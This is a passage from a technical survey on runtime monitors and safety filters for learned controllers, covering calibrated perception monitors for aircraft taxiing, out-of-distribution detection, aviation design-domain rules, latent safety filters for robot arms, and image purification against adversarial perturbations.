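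During a new run, the monitor compares each image's score with the threshold. It misses the first fault only if it raises no alarm at any step up to and including that fault. This is at most as likely as a low score at the fault itself, which the ranking argument bounds, so the bound on the miss rate doesn't grow with the length of the run. An early alarm is safe because a fallback plan exists at every step.

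The theorem gives no similar guarantee about how often false alarms occur. Each additional image adds another chance that the monitor will stop the aircraft unnecessarily.

The calibration runs must use the same controller as later runs, because the controller affects which images the camera takes. Sinha and colleagues used a supervisor that got the true position from the simulator and triggered the fallback at the first fault. Under the assumptions of the theorem, this also keeps the calibration runs safe. On a real runway, engineers would need another accurate way to measure position during calibration.

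### Results on the simulated runway

Each simulated run started in clear weather and changed at a random time to bad visibility of a random kind and severity. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The rate of missed faults stayed below the theoretical bound for every setting they tried. The rate of false alarms, meaning stops in runs where no fault occurred, was close to zero for risk levels as low as 5%.

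At a risk level of 10%, the experiments produced no violations of the limits. The bound is pessimistic because a missed fault does not always take the aircraft off the runway. The error may exceed the tolerance only slightly, or the alarm may come a few images late but still in time. The 10% is also a share of the runs in which a fault occurs, so if half of all runs have a fault, at most 5% of all runs have a missed one.

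More than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in a failure. The other stops were unnecessary, though many followed a real perception fault. Sinha and colleagues call this a weakness and suggest tuning monitors to detect only the errors that would lead to a failure.

They also point out that calibration took orders of magnitude fewer samples than training the network, but this compares 100 runs with 40,000 images, and each run contains many images. The supervisor also needed the true position at every step up to the first fault. Still, an airline could realistically carry out 100 taxi runs at a new airport, and that number does not depend on the size of the network.

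### What the calibration has to cover

The 100 calibration runs included the bad weather, so the method certifies a network for conditions that are new to the network but not to the monitor. If the conditions change again after calibration, the bound on the miss rate increases by the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of faults. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. Suppose a fifth of all faults at a new airport come from fog, which never occurred during calibration. The distance is then at least 0.2, so a bound of 10% on the miss rate rises to at least 30%. The monitor might still detect the fog, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Sinha and colleagues note that nobody can bound the total variation distance tightly without further assumptions.

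The proof also assumes that the remaining sensors stay accurate and the disturbances stay within their bound. Rain could violate the second assumption just as it makes the camera unusable, because a wet runway lengthens the stopping distance. If the aircraft in the braking example brakes at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 77 metres to stop from its top speed. It could drift more than 9 metres sideways and leave the runway even though the alarm came in time. The designers therefore have to plan the fallback for a wet runway even in dry weather.

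The framework also doesn't allow a return to normal operation after an alarm, so an aircraft that stops for a brief shower remains on the runway until someone takes over.

### Recognising unfamiliar images in general

If a monitor could recognise every unfamiliar image without using recorded faults, its calibration runs would not need to include the new weather. One candidate is a generative model that learns the probability density of the training images and flags any image whose density, called its likelihood, is low.

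This can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. The paper shows that one class of models would have this problem whatever parameter values training produced. The models seem to capture low-level pixel statistics rather than what the image shows.

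Part of the explanation is that, in many dimensions, a model can assign its highest density to an image it would almost never produce. For example, a model might draw each of the 3,072 colour values of a 32-by-32 image independently from a bell curve centred on medium grey, with a standard deviation of 1. The logarithm of an image's likelihood is then a constant minus half the sum of the squared deviations from grey. For a typical image from this model, the sum is about 3,072, so the log-likelihood is about 1,536 below the constant. For a uniformly medium-grey image, the sum is zero, so that image has the highest likelihood even though the model would almost never produce it. Other images that vary less than the training images can have high likelihoods for the same reason.

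A natural fix is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones, which would catch the grey image. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests this idea on batches of images by measuring how far a batch's average likelihood is from the value expected for training data. For one model trained on celebrity faces, batches of CIFAR photographs had average likelihoods closer to the expected value than batches of new faces did, so no threshold could reject the photographs without also rejecting the faces. Two other kinds of model showed less overlap, so the result depends on the model as well as the data.

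Better models cannot remove the problem completely. Fang, Li and Liu (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that, in several settings, no method that learns from familiar data alone is guaranteed to approach the lowest achievable error. To see how this can happen, suppose that each input is a single number, that familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that half of all inputs in use are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar inputs lie between 2 and 3, the best detector accepts everything between 0 and 1. If they lie between 0.5 and 1, the best detector rejects that range, which stops all the unfamiliar inputs but also half of the familiar ones. The training data are the same in both cases, so no method that uses only those data can choose the right detector in both.

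The main question is which unfamiliar inputs the designers have to expect. Fang and colleagues find that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, for instance because real unfamiliar images do not overlap with familiar ones in the way a theorem requires.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that the negative results are less severe under a weaker definition of learning. Uniform learnability requires one number of samples to be enough for every problem in a class, while non-uniform learnability lets the number depend on the problem. Several cases that are not uniformly learnable are non-uniformly learnable, and the paper provides algorithms for all learnable cases. This is encouraging for research but less helpful for certification, because if the number of samples depends on unknown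 features of the problem, an engineer may not be able to tell in advance whether 40,000 images are enough.

Sinha and colleagues avoid the impossibility results by using recorded faults from the new conditions. They also don't need to define what makes an image unfamiliar, because their calibration counts only errors beyond the tolerance. A picture of fresh snow may look nothing like the training data and still give a good position estimate.

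### Monitors that estimate the position themselves

An aircraft with a second source of position does not need to judge whether its images look familiar. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes such a design by the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, funded by the American defence research agency DARPA. A neural network again finds the centreline in camera images and steers the aircraft. Three monitors estimate the distance from the centreline by conventional means:

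- A GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. The system prefers this estimate.
- A computer vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS position.
- An inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations. The system uses it only if both of the others are unavailable.

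The inertial monitor comes last because its errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in the measured sideways acceleration causes a position error of 2 metres after 20 seconds and 8 metres after 40.

A separate module chooses the monitor with the highest confidence, predicts where the aircraft would stop if it braked now, and then commands normal speed, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids unnecessary stops. A fourth monitor checks whether the images the network receives resemble its training data. After a temporary intervention, the aircraft can resume normal taxiing. The framework of Sinha and colleagues has no intermediate command like slow and no way to resume normal operation after an intervention.

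The engineers tested the design with networks they had deliberately trained badly. One network trained only on morning images had to steer at 4 p.m., and another trained only on afternoon images had to steer at noon. In both demonstrations, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, which presents the project, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and a simulated defect in the learned component. Cofer's slides give no error rates and report no trial on a real aircraft.

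The guarantee also differs because it covers the software that selects a monitor and issues the commands. The engineers generated this software from formal specifications, together with a proof that it is correct. The proof shows that the software responds properly to the monitors' estimates, but not that the estimates are right. Heavy rain presumably degrades the computer vision monitor as well as the network, so safety then depends on GPS and the inertial sensors. Cofer also questions whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network itself.

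An aircraft with good GPS may still need the network for steering, because a monitor can be less accurate than the controller it supervises. A position estimate that is certain to be accurate to within 2 metres is too rough for following the centreline closely, but it is enough to stop the aircraft before it reaches an edge 6 metres away.

### Declared operating conditions in aviation rules

Aviation regulators address the same problem by asking manufacturers to declare the conditions in which a learned component may operate, called its operational design domain. Torens and Gupta (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, give examples including a range of altitudes, lighting conditions, rain, snow and fog, a permitted area on the map, or operation only between 10 am and 2 pm. This restricts inputs by rule, since the component must not operate outside its declared domain.

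The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still writing its rules. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. It suggests that authorities ask applicants where the boundaries of that domain lie and how they will detect declining performance and data drift after deployment. Torens and Gupta read the guidance more strictly, as requiring supervision of environmental conditions during operation, including a check that those conditions match the training data. In flight tests, Torens and colleagues have demonstrated a monitor for the operational design domain combined with out-of-distribution detection.

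EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency had not responded to the public comments as of 10 September 2026, and that a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The first proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. An aircraft that taxis without a pilot would probably count as advanced automation, which EASA addresses in a separate concept paper that was open for comment until August 2026.

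Stefani (2026) explains that the guidelines also require applicants to show that they have covered the operational design domain completely. This resembles the problem of covering a region with training points. Six conditions with five levels each already give 15,625 combinations. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, criticises the lack of guidance on deriving a domain for the learned component from assumptions about the whole system's operation.

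A declared domain works well for conditions that someone anticipated and that the aircraft can measure without the camera. A rule that allowed only morning operation would have kept an aircraft using Cofer's morning-trained network from starting to taxi at four in the afternoon. Rain is also easy to exclude, but a rule against rain would stop the aircraft in drizzle that the network can handle. The aircraft would continue with a dirty lens or a freshly repainted centreline if no rule excluded them. Monitors that compare positions can catch those cases if their own estimates remain accurate.

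## Keeping a robot close to its training data

A manufacturer can declare the weather and hours in which an aircraft may taxi, but it would be much harder to declare in advance which ways a wooden tower may lean while a robot arm pulls blocks out of it. Several methods instead compute a region from the states and actions in the robot's training data, then choose actions that keep the robot inside that region. These methods defend against state shift, which the robot's own actions cause. The first two methods below need a measured state, while the later ones work from camera images and have much weaker guarantees.

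### The rarest moment ahead

To correct the short-sightedness of one-step density checks, Kang and colleagues propose the Lyapunov density model, which scores an action by the rarest moment it will lead to. Let P(s, a) be the probability density of the training data at state s and action a, so that −log P(s, a) is large for rare pairs. The score is

G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of [ max over all steps t ≥ 0 of −log P(s_t, a_t) ].

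The maximum picks out the rarest pair along a trajectory. Taking the minimum means assuming that the controller makes the best possible choices after its first action.

Suppose the cut-off is a density of 0.1, which corresponds to a score of 2.30, and the controller can choose between two actions. The first has a density of 0.5 but leads to states where no action has a density above 0.01. The second has a density of 0.3, and the best action at every later step also has a density of 0.3.

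| | Density now | Best density later | −log P now | G | Passes density check | Passes check on G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 | yes | no |
| Second action | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 1.20 | yes | yes |

To compute G, we start with G = −log P everywhere and repeat the update

G(s, a) ← max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) },

where s′ is the state that follows s under action a. The first action's score starts at 0.69. One update raises it to 4.61, because every action in the next state scores at least that much. Scores never fall during this process, and they converge to the true G wherever it is finite. The procedure resembles the repeated deletion of states that finds the largest invariant set, but it covers every cut-off at once.

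The main theorem concerns the set of all pairs with G at most −log c, for any cut-off c. Every pair in this set has a density of at least c, because G is never below −log P. After each pair, some next action gives a pair whose G is no higher, so the new pair is also in the set. By induction, the controller can keep the system in the set at every step. This guarantee requires a system without disturbances and an exact G.

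Checking densities over a longer plan does not achieve the same thing. Kang and colleagues construct a counterexample for every planning horizon. In the three-step version, a robot starts at position 0 on a line and earns a reward for moving right. In the data, each step from 0 to 3, each step from 0 to −3, and the action of staying at −3 has a probability of 1/8. At position 3, the data contain, say, a hundred different actions with a probability of 1/800 each. A planner that requires a probability of at least 1/8 at each of the next three steps moves right. The data contain no step back after that first move, so the robot is bound to reach position 3, where every action falls below 1/8. A planner that uses G moves left, because the robot can stay at −3 forever.

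How the developers collected the data determines how large these sets are. Kang and colleagues illustrate this with a system that spirals outwards unless the controller pushes back. If the data come from random actions centred on zero, weak actions are the most common, and they can only stop the spiral near the origin. At a high cut-off, the set in which the controller can keep the system is therefore tiny. If the data come from a noisy controller that stabilises the system, the set includes most of the dense region. A smaller dataset of recoveries may therefore be more useful here than a million transitions of random motion.

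### When the score is itself learned

In practice nobody knows the exact density or the equations of motion, so Kang and colleagues train one network to estimate the density and another to estimate G from recorded transitions. Training makes the average error of G small over the data, but the error at a rare pair can still be large. If a pair has probability c and the average error is ε, the error at that pair can be as large as ε/c.

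This is why the cut-off appears in the denominator of their bound. If the density estimate is exact and only a limited number of steps K matters, a controller that takes an action with a learned score of at most −log c can afterwards find actions that satisfy

log P ≥ log c − R × K × ε / c.

Here ε is the average fitting error of one update, and R is the largest factor by which any sequence of actions can raise the density. For a cut-off of 0.1, R = 10 and K = 20, an ε of 0.0005 lowers the guaranteed density from 0.1 to 0.037, and an ε of 0.0015 lowers it to 0.005. The theorem still holds, but as ε grows, the density it guarantees soon falls far below the cut-off the designer chose.

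Discounting, which gives distant steps less weight to make learning easier, weakens the bound further. With a discount factor of 0.9, a cut-off of 0.1 guarantees a density of only 0.0014 after ten steps, even if the networks fit perfectly. The bound resets each time the planner finds another action that passes.

Kang and colleagues tested controllers in simulation on three tasks: moving a one-legged hopper, landing a lunar lander, and regulating a patient's blood glucose with insulin. For each task, they trained a model of the dynamics on between 1 and 8.5 million transitions and planned with it. They compared a constraint on G with a constraint on density alone, a constraint on the disagreement among five models, and no constraint. The constraint on G gave the highest reward on all three tasks, and the unconstrained planner rarely succeeded.

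Performance depended heavily on the cut-off. The hopper fell over when the cut-off was too lax and stood still when it was too strict. Standing still kept it among familiar states but did not get it to its target. The main comparison used the best cut-off for each method, which a user would have to find by trial.

For the hopper and the lander, they assigned low densities by hand to the states in which a run had ended early, so G contained some direct information about failure. The density constraint they compared with G seems to have used the uncorrected densities. This difference may explain part of G's advantage on those two tasks, though G also did best on the glucose task, where they made no such correction.

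### Bounding the model's error

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a network can be inaccurate even on familiar inputs. Density measures how often something occurred in the data, not how well the network learned it. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the model's error to define the region the robot must stay in.

They compare the learned model's prediction of the next state with the true next state. Within the trusted domain, which is a union of balls around training points, the difference between the two is at most

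ε = L × b + e.

Here e is the largest error at a training point in the domain, b is the largest distance from any point in the domain to a training point, and L is a Lipschitz constant of the error. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, L = 0.192, b = 0.363 and e = 0.116, which gives ε = 0.186. Before building the domain, the method discards training points where the model does badly, so the domain excludes situations the model has learned poorly, even common ones that a density cut-off would keep.

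The planner keeps every planned state and action at least ε away from the edge of the domain. During execution, the controller measures the real state at each step and solves for the action that the learned model predicts will lead exactly to the next planned state. The model is wrong by at most ε, so the real system lands within ε of that state. This holds at every step, so errors do not accumulate and a plan can be of any length.

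The alternative in the table below is a planner that used a learned model but ignored the trusted domain. All systems were simulated, and every run used feedback from the measured state.

| System | Training points | Guaranteed error | Worst error, with the domain | Worst error, ignoring the domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 states | 9,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor, 6 states | 9 million | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 153 |
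| Arm, 7 joints | 2,475 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

When the quadrotor was not restricted to the domain, feedback increased its average worst-case error from 4.3 to 10.6, because each correction relied on a model that was badly wrong outside the domain.

The arm needed only 2,475 points, although each has 14 dimensions (seven joint angles and seven actions). The points lie along and around an expert's trajectories and do not cover the whole space. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen had suggested this kind of sampling for predictive controllers. It requires a separate proof, which the feedback argument provides here.

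The method applies only if the true system is deterministic and has at least as many actions as states. The simulated quadrotor met the second condition because it had six states and six independent velocity commands. An ordinary quadrotor has four rotors and twelve states, so the method doesn't apply to it.

The guarantee is also probabilistic, because Knuth and colleagues estimate three Lipschitz constants from samples. For each constant, they draw batches of random pairs of points and record the steepest slope in each batch. They then fit a distribution that has an upper limit to these slopes, and use that limit plus a margin as the estimate. Each estimate is meant to be at least as large as the true constant with probability 97.5%, which gives 0.975³, or about 93%, for all three together. If all three are large enough, the proof covers every step of every run. The 97.5% holds only in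 the limit of infinitely large batches. A statistical test found no sign that the fitted distribution was wrong, but this does not show that it is right.

In a second test, the arm had to avoid a table. Over 20 plans, the worst error was 0.107, just below the guaranteed bound of 0.111. No collision occurred, although the planner checked for collisions only at random samples of the arm's possible positions and could have missed one.

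### Learning the boundary from images

A robot that has only a camera needs an encoder before it can measure its distance to a training state. The encoder is a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state or code. A second network, the latent dynamics model, predicts the next code from the current code and the action. The two networks together form a world model, which a computer can use to predict the consequences of an action without moving the robot.

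Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, learn a region in the space of codes by training a function B to be positive for codes from safe demonstrations and negative elsewhere. They also train B to fall only slowly under the demonstrated actions when it is near zero. These are the conditions for a control barrier function, so B can be used to build a safety filter.

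The demonstrations contain no failures. To obtain negative examples, the training procedure picks actions that the demonstrator would be unlikely to take, uses the world model to predict the code one step later, and treats that code as unsafe. The approach therefore requires that no demonstration include an irrecoverable state, and it may reject safe actions that nobody demonstrated.

They tested the filter in two simulations with 64-by-64-pixel images. In the first, a robot in a room heads straight for its goal, even when an obstacle is in the way. In the second, a car drives straight ahead at 3.5 metres per second in a corridor with right-angled turns, so only the filter can steer it away from the walls. Comparison filters limited either how unusual an action was or how much the predictions of several dynamics models differed. The table gives the share of time spent in collision (or, in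 the first simulation, outside the room), using the best of three thresholds for each comparison filter.

| | Robot in a room | Car in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.28% | 1.56% |
| Limit on unusual actions | 2.48% | 8.78% |
| Limit on disagreement | 42.9% | 78.6% |

The limit on unusual actions, which had the advantage of using the true state, did fairly well but changed the proposed actions far more than the barrier function did. In the corridor, its total intervention was 751 on the paper's scale, compared with 278 for the barrier function.

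These results are empirical. Castañeda and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee that the system stays in any particular set, because training enforces the barrier conditions only at finitely many points, which together have zero volume.

### Imagining the worst future

The barrier function learns only from safe behaviour. Latent safety filters, which Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy introduced in 2025, also learn from recorded failures, such as a robot spilling the contents of a bag. People can recognise such failures in an image but would struggle to write them as equations.

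A latent safety filter adds three learned parts to the world model. A classifier ℓ gives each code a margin, which is negative if the code shows a failure. A value function V gives the worst margin that the robot will meet from now on if it acts as safely as possible:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) },

where z is the current code and z′ the predicted next one. A backup policy chooses the safest action. While the robot works, the filter predicts the code that the proposed action would lead to. If V is above a small threshold there, the robot carries out the action, and otherwise the backup policy takes over.

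The equation for V is the one for G with the signs reversed. G is the lowest achievable maximum of unfamiliarity, whereas V is the highest achievable minimum of safety. If a code has a margin of 0.8 but every available future includes a margin of −0.3 or worse, V is at most −0.3, and the filter intervenes even though the current margin is positive.

If V solved this equation exactly and the world model were right, the induction for safety filters with a known model would apply here too. In practice, reinforcement learning approximates V using the world model's predictions, which can be wrong. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) train a world model on images of a simulated car that must avoid two areas. The data contain no examples of the car entering one of them. When the world model predicts what happens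 if the car drives into that area, the predicted images show the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere in the picture. A filter trained on these predictions classifies driving into the area as safe.

### Treating disagreement as failure

UNISafe counts a world model's prediction as a failure if the training data doesn't support it well enough. It trains several networks that each predict the next code as a bell curve, then subtracts the average spread of the individual curves from the spread of all the curves combined. If the networks all predict the same wide curve, the outcome is noisy but the difference is zero. If they predict narrow curves in different places, the difference is large, which suggests that there wasn't enough data to determine the right curve.

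This disagreement u becomes an additional part of the code, and the margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a scaling constant. With κ = 1, a margin of 0.8, an ε of 1.0 and a disagreement of 1.5, the new margin is −0.5. V then steers the robot away from situations that lead to this prediction, in the same way as it does for known failures.

UNISafe measures disagreement about a transition, which is a code paired with an action. Checking only whether the predicted code is familiar would miss the car's jump, because the car reappears in a familiar place.

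UNISafe sets ε with conformal prediction, but this controls a different error from the one in the aircraft example. Sinha and colleagues calibrated their monitor on recorded faults, which bounded the rate of missed faults. UNISafe calibrates only on familiar trajectories, since examples of the unknown are by definition unavailable. It can therefore guarantee that a stated share of familiar transitions will pass, but not what share of unfamiliar ones it will catch.

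Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy tested UNISafe on three tasks in simulation and on a Franka robot arm, all controlled from images. In one task, a person played Jenga by steering the arm remotely. They report that the filter detected danger in advance and reliably proposed backup actions that led back to familiar situations, even though the training data covered only some of the ways to fail.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

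In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) looked for conditions in which this kind of filter fails. In their first test, a simulated car drives through a slippery area that makes it 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The car's position, heading and actions are all familiar, so networks trained on the same data make similar predictions. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle, and it was no higher inside the slippery area than outside.

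Disagreement missed the slippery floor because it is computed from the image and the action, and neither shows beforehand that the floor will change how the robot moves. A density check would have missed it for the same reason.

Cao and Bansal's filter therefore measures, at each step, the distance between the predicted code and the code that the encoder computes from the new image. Recent distances determine the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V it can find in that ball. When the car entered the slippery area, the prediction error rose sharply, the ball grew, and the filter steered away in time.

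Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. In the experiments, the target was for the error to exceed the radius on 20% of steps. Each time it did, an internal level fell by 0.04, which made later balls larger. Otherwise, the level rose by 0.01. These changes cancel if the error exceeds the radius on one step in five, whatever causes the errors. A fixed maximum, calibrated on whole trajectories, caps the radius because very large balls would contain meaningless codes.

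Cao and Bansal's theorem bounds the share of steps on which the error exceeds the capped radius. In their hardware experiment's settings, there is at least a 75% probability that this share is at most 0.45 + 17/T for a run of T steps. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, the bound is 56%. The theorem therefore allows the prediction to fall outside the ball on more than half of the steps, and it does not bound the number of accidents. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may be false as soon as the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal state that their method provides no formal guarantee of safety.

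The hardware results are better than the theorem. A Franka arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In each of three conditions, the experiment replayed 20 recordings that would have failed and 20 that would have succeeded, with each of four filters, for 480 runs in total.

- Under conditions like those in training, all the filters rescued many of the failing runs.
- When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many, while the original latent filter and one that adapts its threshold prevented few failures.
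- When the filter received images that were ten steps old, about two-thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescued half as many runs as the new one.

Each old image was familiar on its own, which may explain why UNISafe responded weakly. Its disagreement score stayed below the threshold in the run examined in detail.

### The price of caution

Replays don't show whether a filter would stall the arm, because the recorded actions continue whatever the filter does. Cao and Bansal also ran a simulation in which the arm's policy reacted to the filter. The arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase, while they changed the time step of the world model or delayed its images. UNISafe had the fewest failures of all the filters, but it often left the task unfinished. It repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and handed control to the backup policy until the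 arm stalled. The new filter had more failures than UNISafe but the highest success rate.

This resembles the hopper's strict cut-off. Which filter is better depends on the consequences of a failure. If an arm stalls, the vase stays standing and someone can restart the arm, but a flying robot might not be able to stop safely.

Some of the lost performance comes from switching abruptly to the backup policy. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) set out to use barrier functions to replace the switch with a gradual correction. They found that existing value functions are unsuitable for this, because a classifier that jumps from "safe" to "unsafe" makes V jump too. They trained smoother margins and included the working policy's own actions in the training data for V, which doubled the task completion rate compared with switching filters.

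A safety filter can also be too cautious because it guards against outcomes that cannot happen. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, argue that distance between codes is a poor guide to what is physically possible. They use the example of a simulated car whose steering randomly reverses. Turning right to avoid an obstacle is risky, since the car may turn left into it, but driving straight past the obstacle is safe, because reversing a steering angle of zero changes nothing. A filter that searches nearby codes may still find one in which the car driving straight has turned into the obstacle, and so block a safe action.

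The search allows only alternative futures that pass a test for unfamiliar codes and stay close to the world model's prediction. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure of difference between distributions that was used to train the model. Conformal prediction calibrates the resulting set of futures. On a Franka arm, a safety filter that plans for the worst future in this set reduced failures from 44% to 13%. When the robot compared several proposed actions by their worst plausible outcomes, its success rate rose from 35% to 70%.

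Seo and Bajcsy derive their disturbances from the uncertainty in the model's predictions, which reflects variation in the training data. This prepares the robot for friction within the range seen in training, and lets it be careful from the first step. Friction outside that range may never appear in their set of disturbances. Cao and Bansal's filter can respond to such friction, but only after the world model's predictions are visibly wrong, so it depends on having enough time left to recover.

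### What the code leaves out

Even an exact V for a perfectly calibrated world model would describe only the encoder's codes. The robot could therefore still be unsafe if the encoder gives a safe situation and an unsafe one the same code.

In the one-number system from the first section, clipping is a very simple encoder. It gives the true states 1 and 4 the same code, although the controller's response keeps state 1 in the validated range and lets state 4 diverge. Any value function that receives only the code must give both states the same value, so it is wrong about one of them. More training would not help, because clipping removes the difference between the states before the value function receives its input.

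The same problem occurs with cameras. Seo and Bajcsy describe a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion either serves the egg properly or flips it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, and the oil may not be visible. An encoder can also discard information that is in the image. It learns mainly to reconstruct images and predict codes. A narrow gap between two blocks in a tower takes up only a few pixels, so leaving it out hardly affects the training error, but the gap may determine whether the tower falls.

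A certificate for the robot would therefore need two further proofs: that no code in the certified set represents a failed or irrecoverable real state, and that, for every real state behind a code, the next code lies within the error allowed around the prediction. Dean and colleagues avoided the first difficulty in their work on cameras by assuming that each image identifies a single state. For the second, conformal calibration shows only how often the next code will fall within the allowed error, in conditions like those of the calibration runs. Measuring the prediction error is not a full check either, because it compares only two codes. If the encoder leaves out the gap between the blocks both before and after a move, the predicted and observed codes agree despite the gap.

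Kang and colleagues extend their density guarantee to systems whose full state the controller cannot observe, but the extended guarantee includes an additional error term. A filter could also assume that the system is in the worst state that fits the code. In the clipping example, it would then have to treat code 1 as unsafe, even though state 1 itself is safe.

Most world models use several images in a row, which can distinguish some states that look alike in a single image. For example, two images reveal an object's speed. But the amount of oil on a spatula may become apparent only when the egg starts to slide.

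## Repairing images before the controller sees them

A robot can avoid unfamiliar states by choosing its actions carefully, but its actions can't remove rain from a camera image. Designers can instead train a generative model, a network that produces images resembling its training data, and use it to replace each unfamiliar or corrupted image with a similar one that looks normal. This works like the clipping module from the first section, but it restricts inputs to the set of images the model can produce instead of the range from −1 to 1.

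Most of this research is on image classifiers, not controllers, and it usually defends against attacks rather than changes in weather. The attacker adds an adversarial perturbation, which is a change to the image that is too small for people to notice but makes the classifier give a wrong answer.

### Searching for the closest normal image

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, project images quite literally. Their generator turns a short list of numbers z into an image G(z). It learned to do this in competition with a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. For a new image x, the method looks for the z that minimises

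‖G(z) − x‖²,

the sum of the squared differences between the two images' pixel values. It starts from several random lists, adjusts each in small steps that reduce the difference, and gives the classifier the best resulting image instead of x. A single search could stop at a poor match, which is why it needs several starts. If the generator cannot reproduce the attacker's perturbation, the perturbation disappears.

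Samangouei and colleagues tested this defence on small greyscale images of handwritten digits and clothing. Attackers without access to the classifier cut its accuracy by up to 70%, and the defence performed consistently across different classifiers. In theory, under ideal training, the average distance from a real image to the closest generated one tends to zero. Dean and Recht's warning about small average errors also applies to this result.

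### Adding noise and removing it

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, avoid the search. Their method, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from images in many small steps. It first mixes the incoming image with noise,

noisy image = √α × image + √(1 − α) × noise,

where α lies between 0 and 1. The model then removes noise until a clean-looking image remains. The added noise should drown out the small perturbation but leave the large shapes recognisable. With too little noise, the perturbation survives. With too much, the model can no longer tell what the picture showed and fills in something else.

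Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer. They also bound the distance between the repaired image and the clean one. This bound equals the size of the perturbation when no noise is added and grows with the noise, so it cannot show that the repaired image is closer to the clean one than the attacked image was.

In the original DiffPure tests on CIFAR-10, a classifier behind DiffPure labelled 70.64% of attacked images correctly, compared with 65.24% for the best earlier method of the same size without extra training data. Later tests adapted to the defence found lower robustness. *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.83% for DiffPure, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) repeats that figure in its account of over-estimated gains. In *TARO* (2026), two standard diffusion purifiers scored 0.0%, although newer ones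 did better.

Diffusion-based purification aims to project a perturbed image back to the clean one, but much of its remaining robustness seems to come from randomness. When Nie and colleagues used a deterministic procedure to remove the noise, the robustness they measured fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) concludes that these models cannot remove adversarial perturbations and depend on randomness instead. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), purification rarely restores the original image and mostly smooths the perturbation into a consistent direction.

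Nie and colleagues state that DiffPure is also too slow for real-time tasks and cannot defend against colour corruptions, which would presumably include the changing light at dusk.

### Why the closest image may be the wrong one

Clipping a number to an interval never moves it further from a true value inside that interval. But the images of a scene form a curved set, and projecting onto a curved set can increase the error. As a simple example, suppose the set is a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin, and a corruption moves the correct point from (1, 0) to (−0.1, 0), a distance of 1.1. The closest point on the circle is then (−1, 0), which is 2 away from the correct point.

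Every point on the circle is equally close to its centre, so when the corrupted point is at the centre, a tiny change in it decides which point the projection returns. A controller that uses the projected output could then receive a position estimate that jumps from one step to the next. The proofs for steering by camera assume that errors change smoothly with the state, so they don't cover such jumps.

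The harm is limited, because if a corruption moves the image by a distance c and the clean image lies in the set, the repaired image is at most 2c from the clean one. The closest image in the set is at most c from the corrupted image, which is c from the clean one. If the clean image lies up to ε outside the set, the bound becomes 2c + ε. But developers don't know ε, because they know the set only through a generator trained on samples. A search like the one in Defense-GAN may also miss the closest image.

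Distance in pixels is also a poor measure of what a picture means. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values between 0 and 1. Brightening every value by 0.01, which hardly anyone would notice, moves the image by

0.01 × √150,528 = 3.88.

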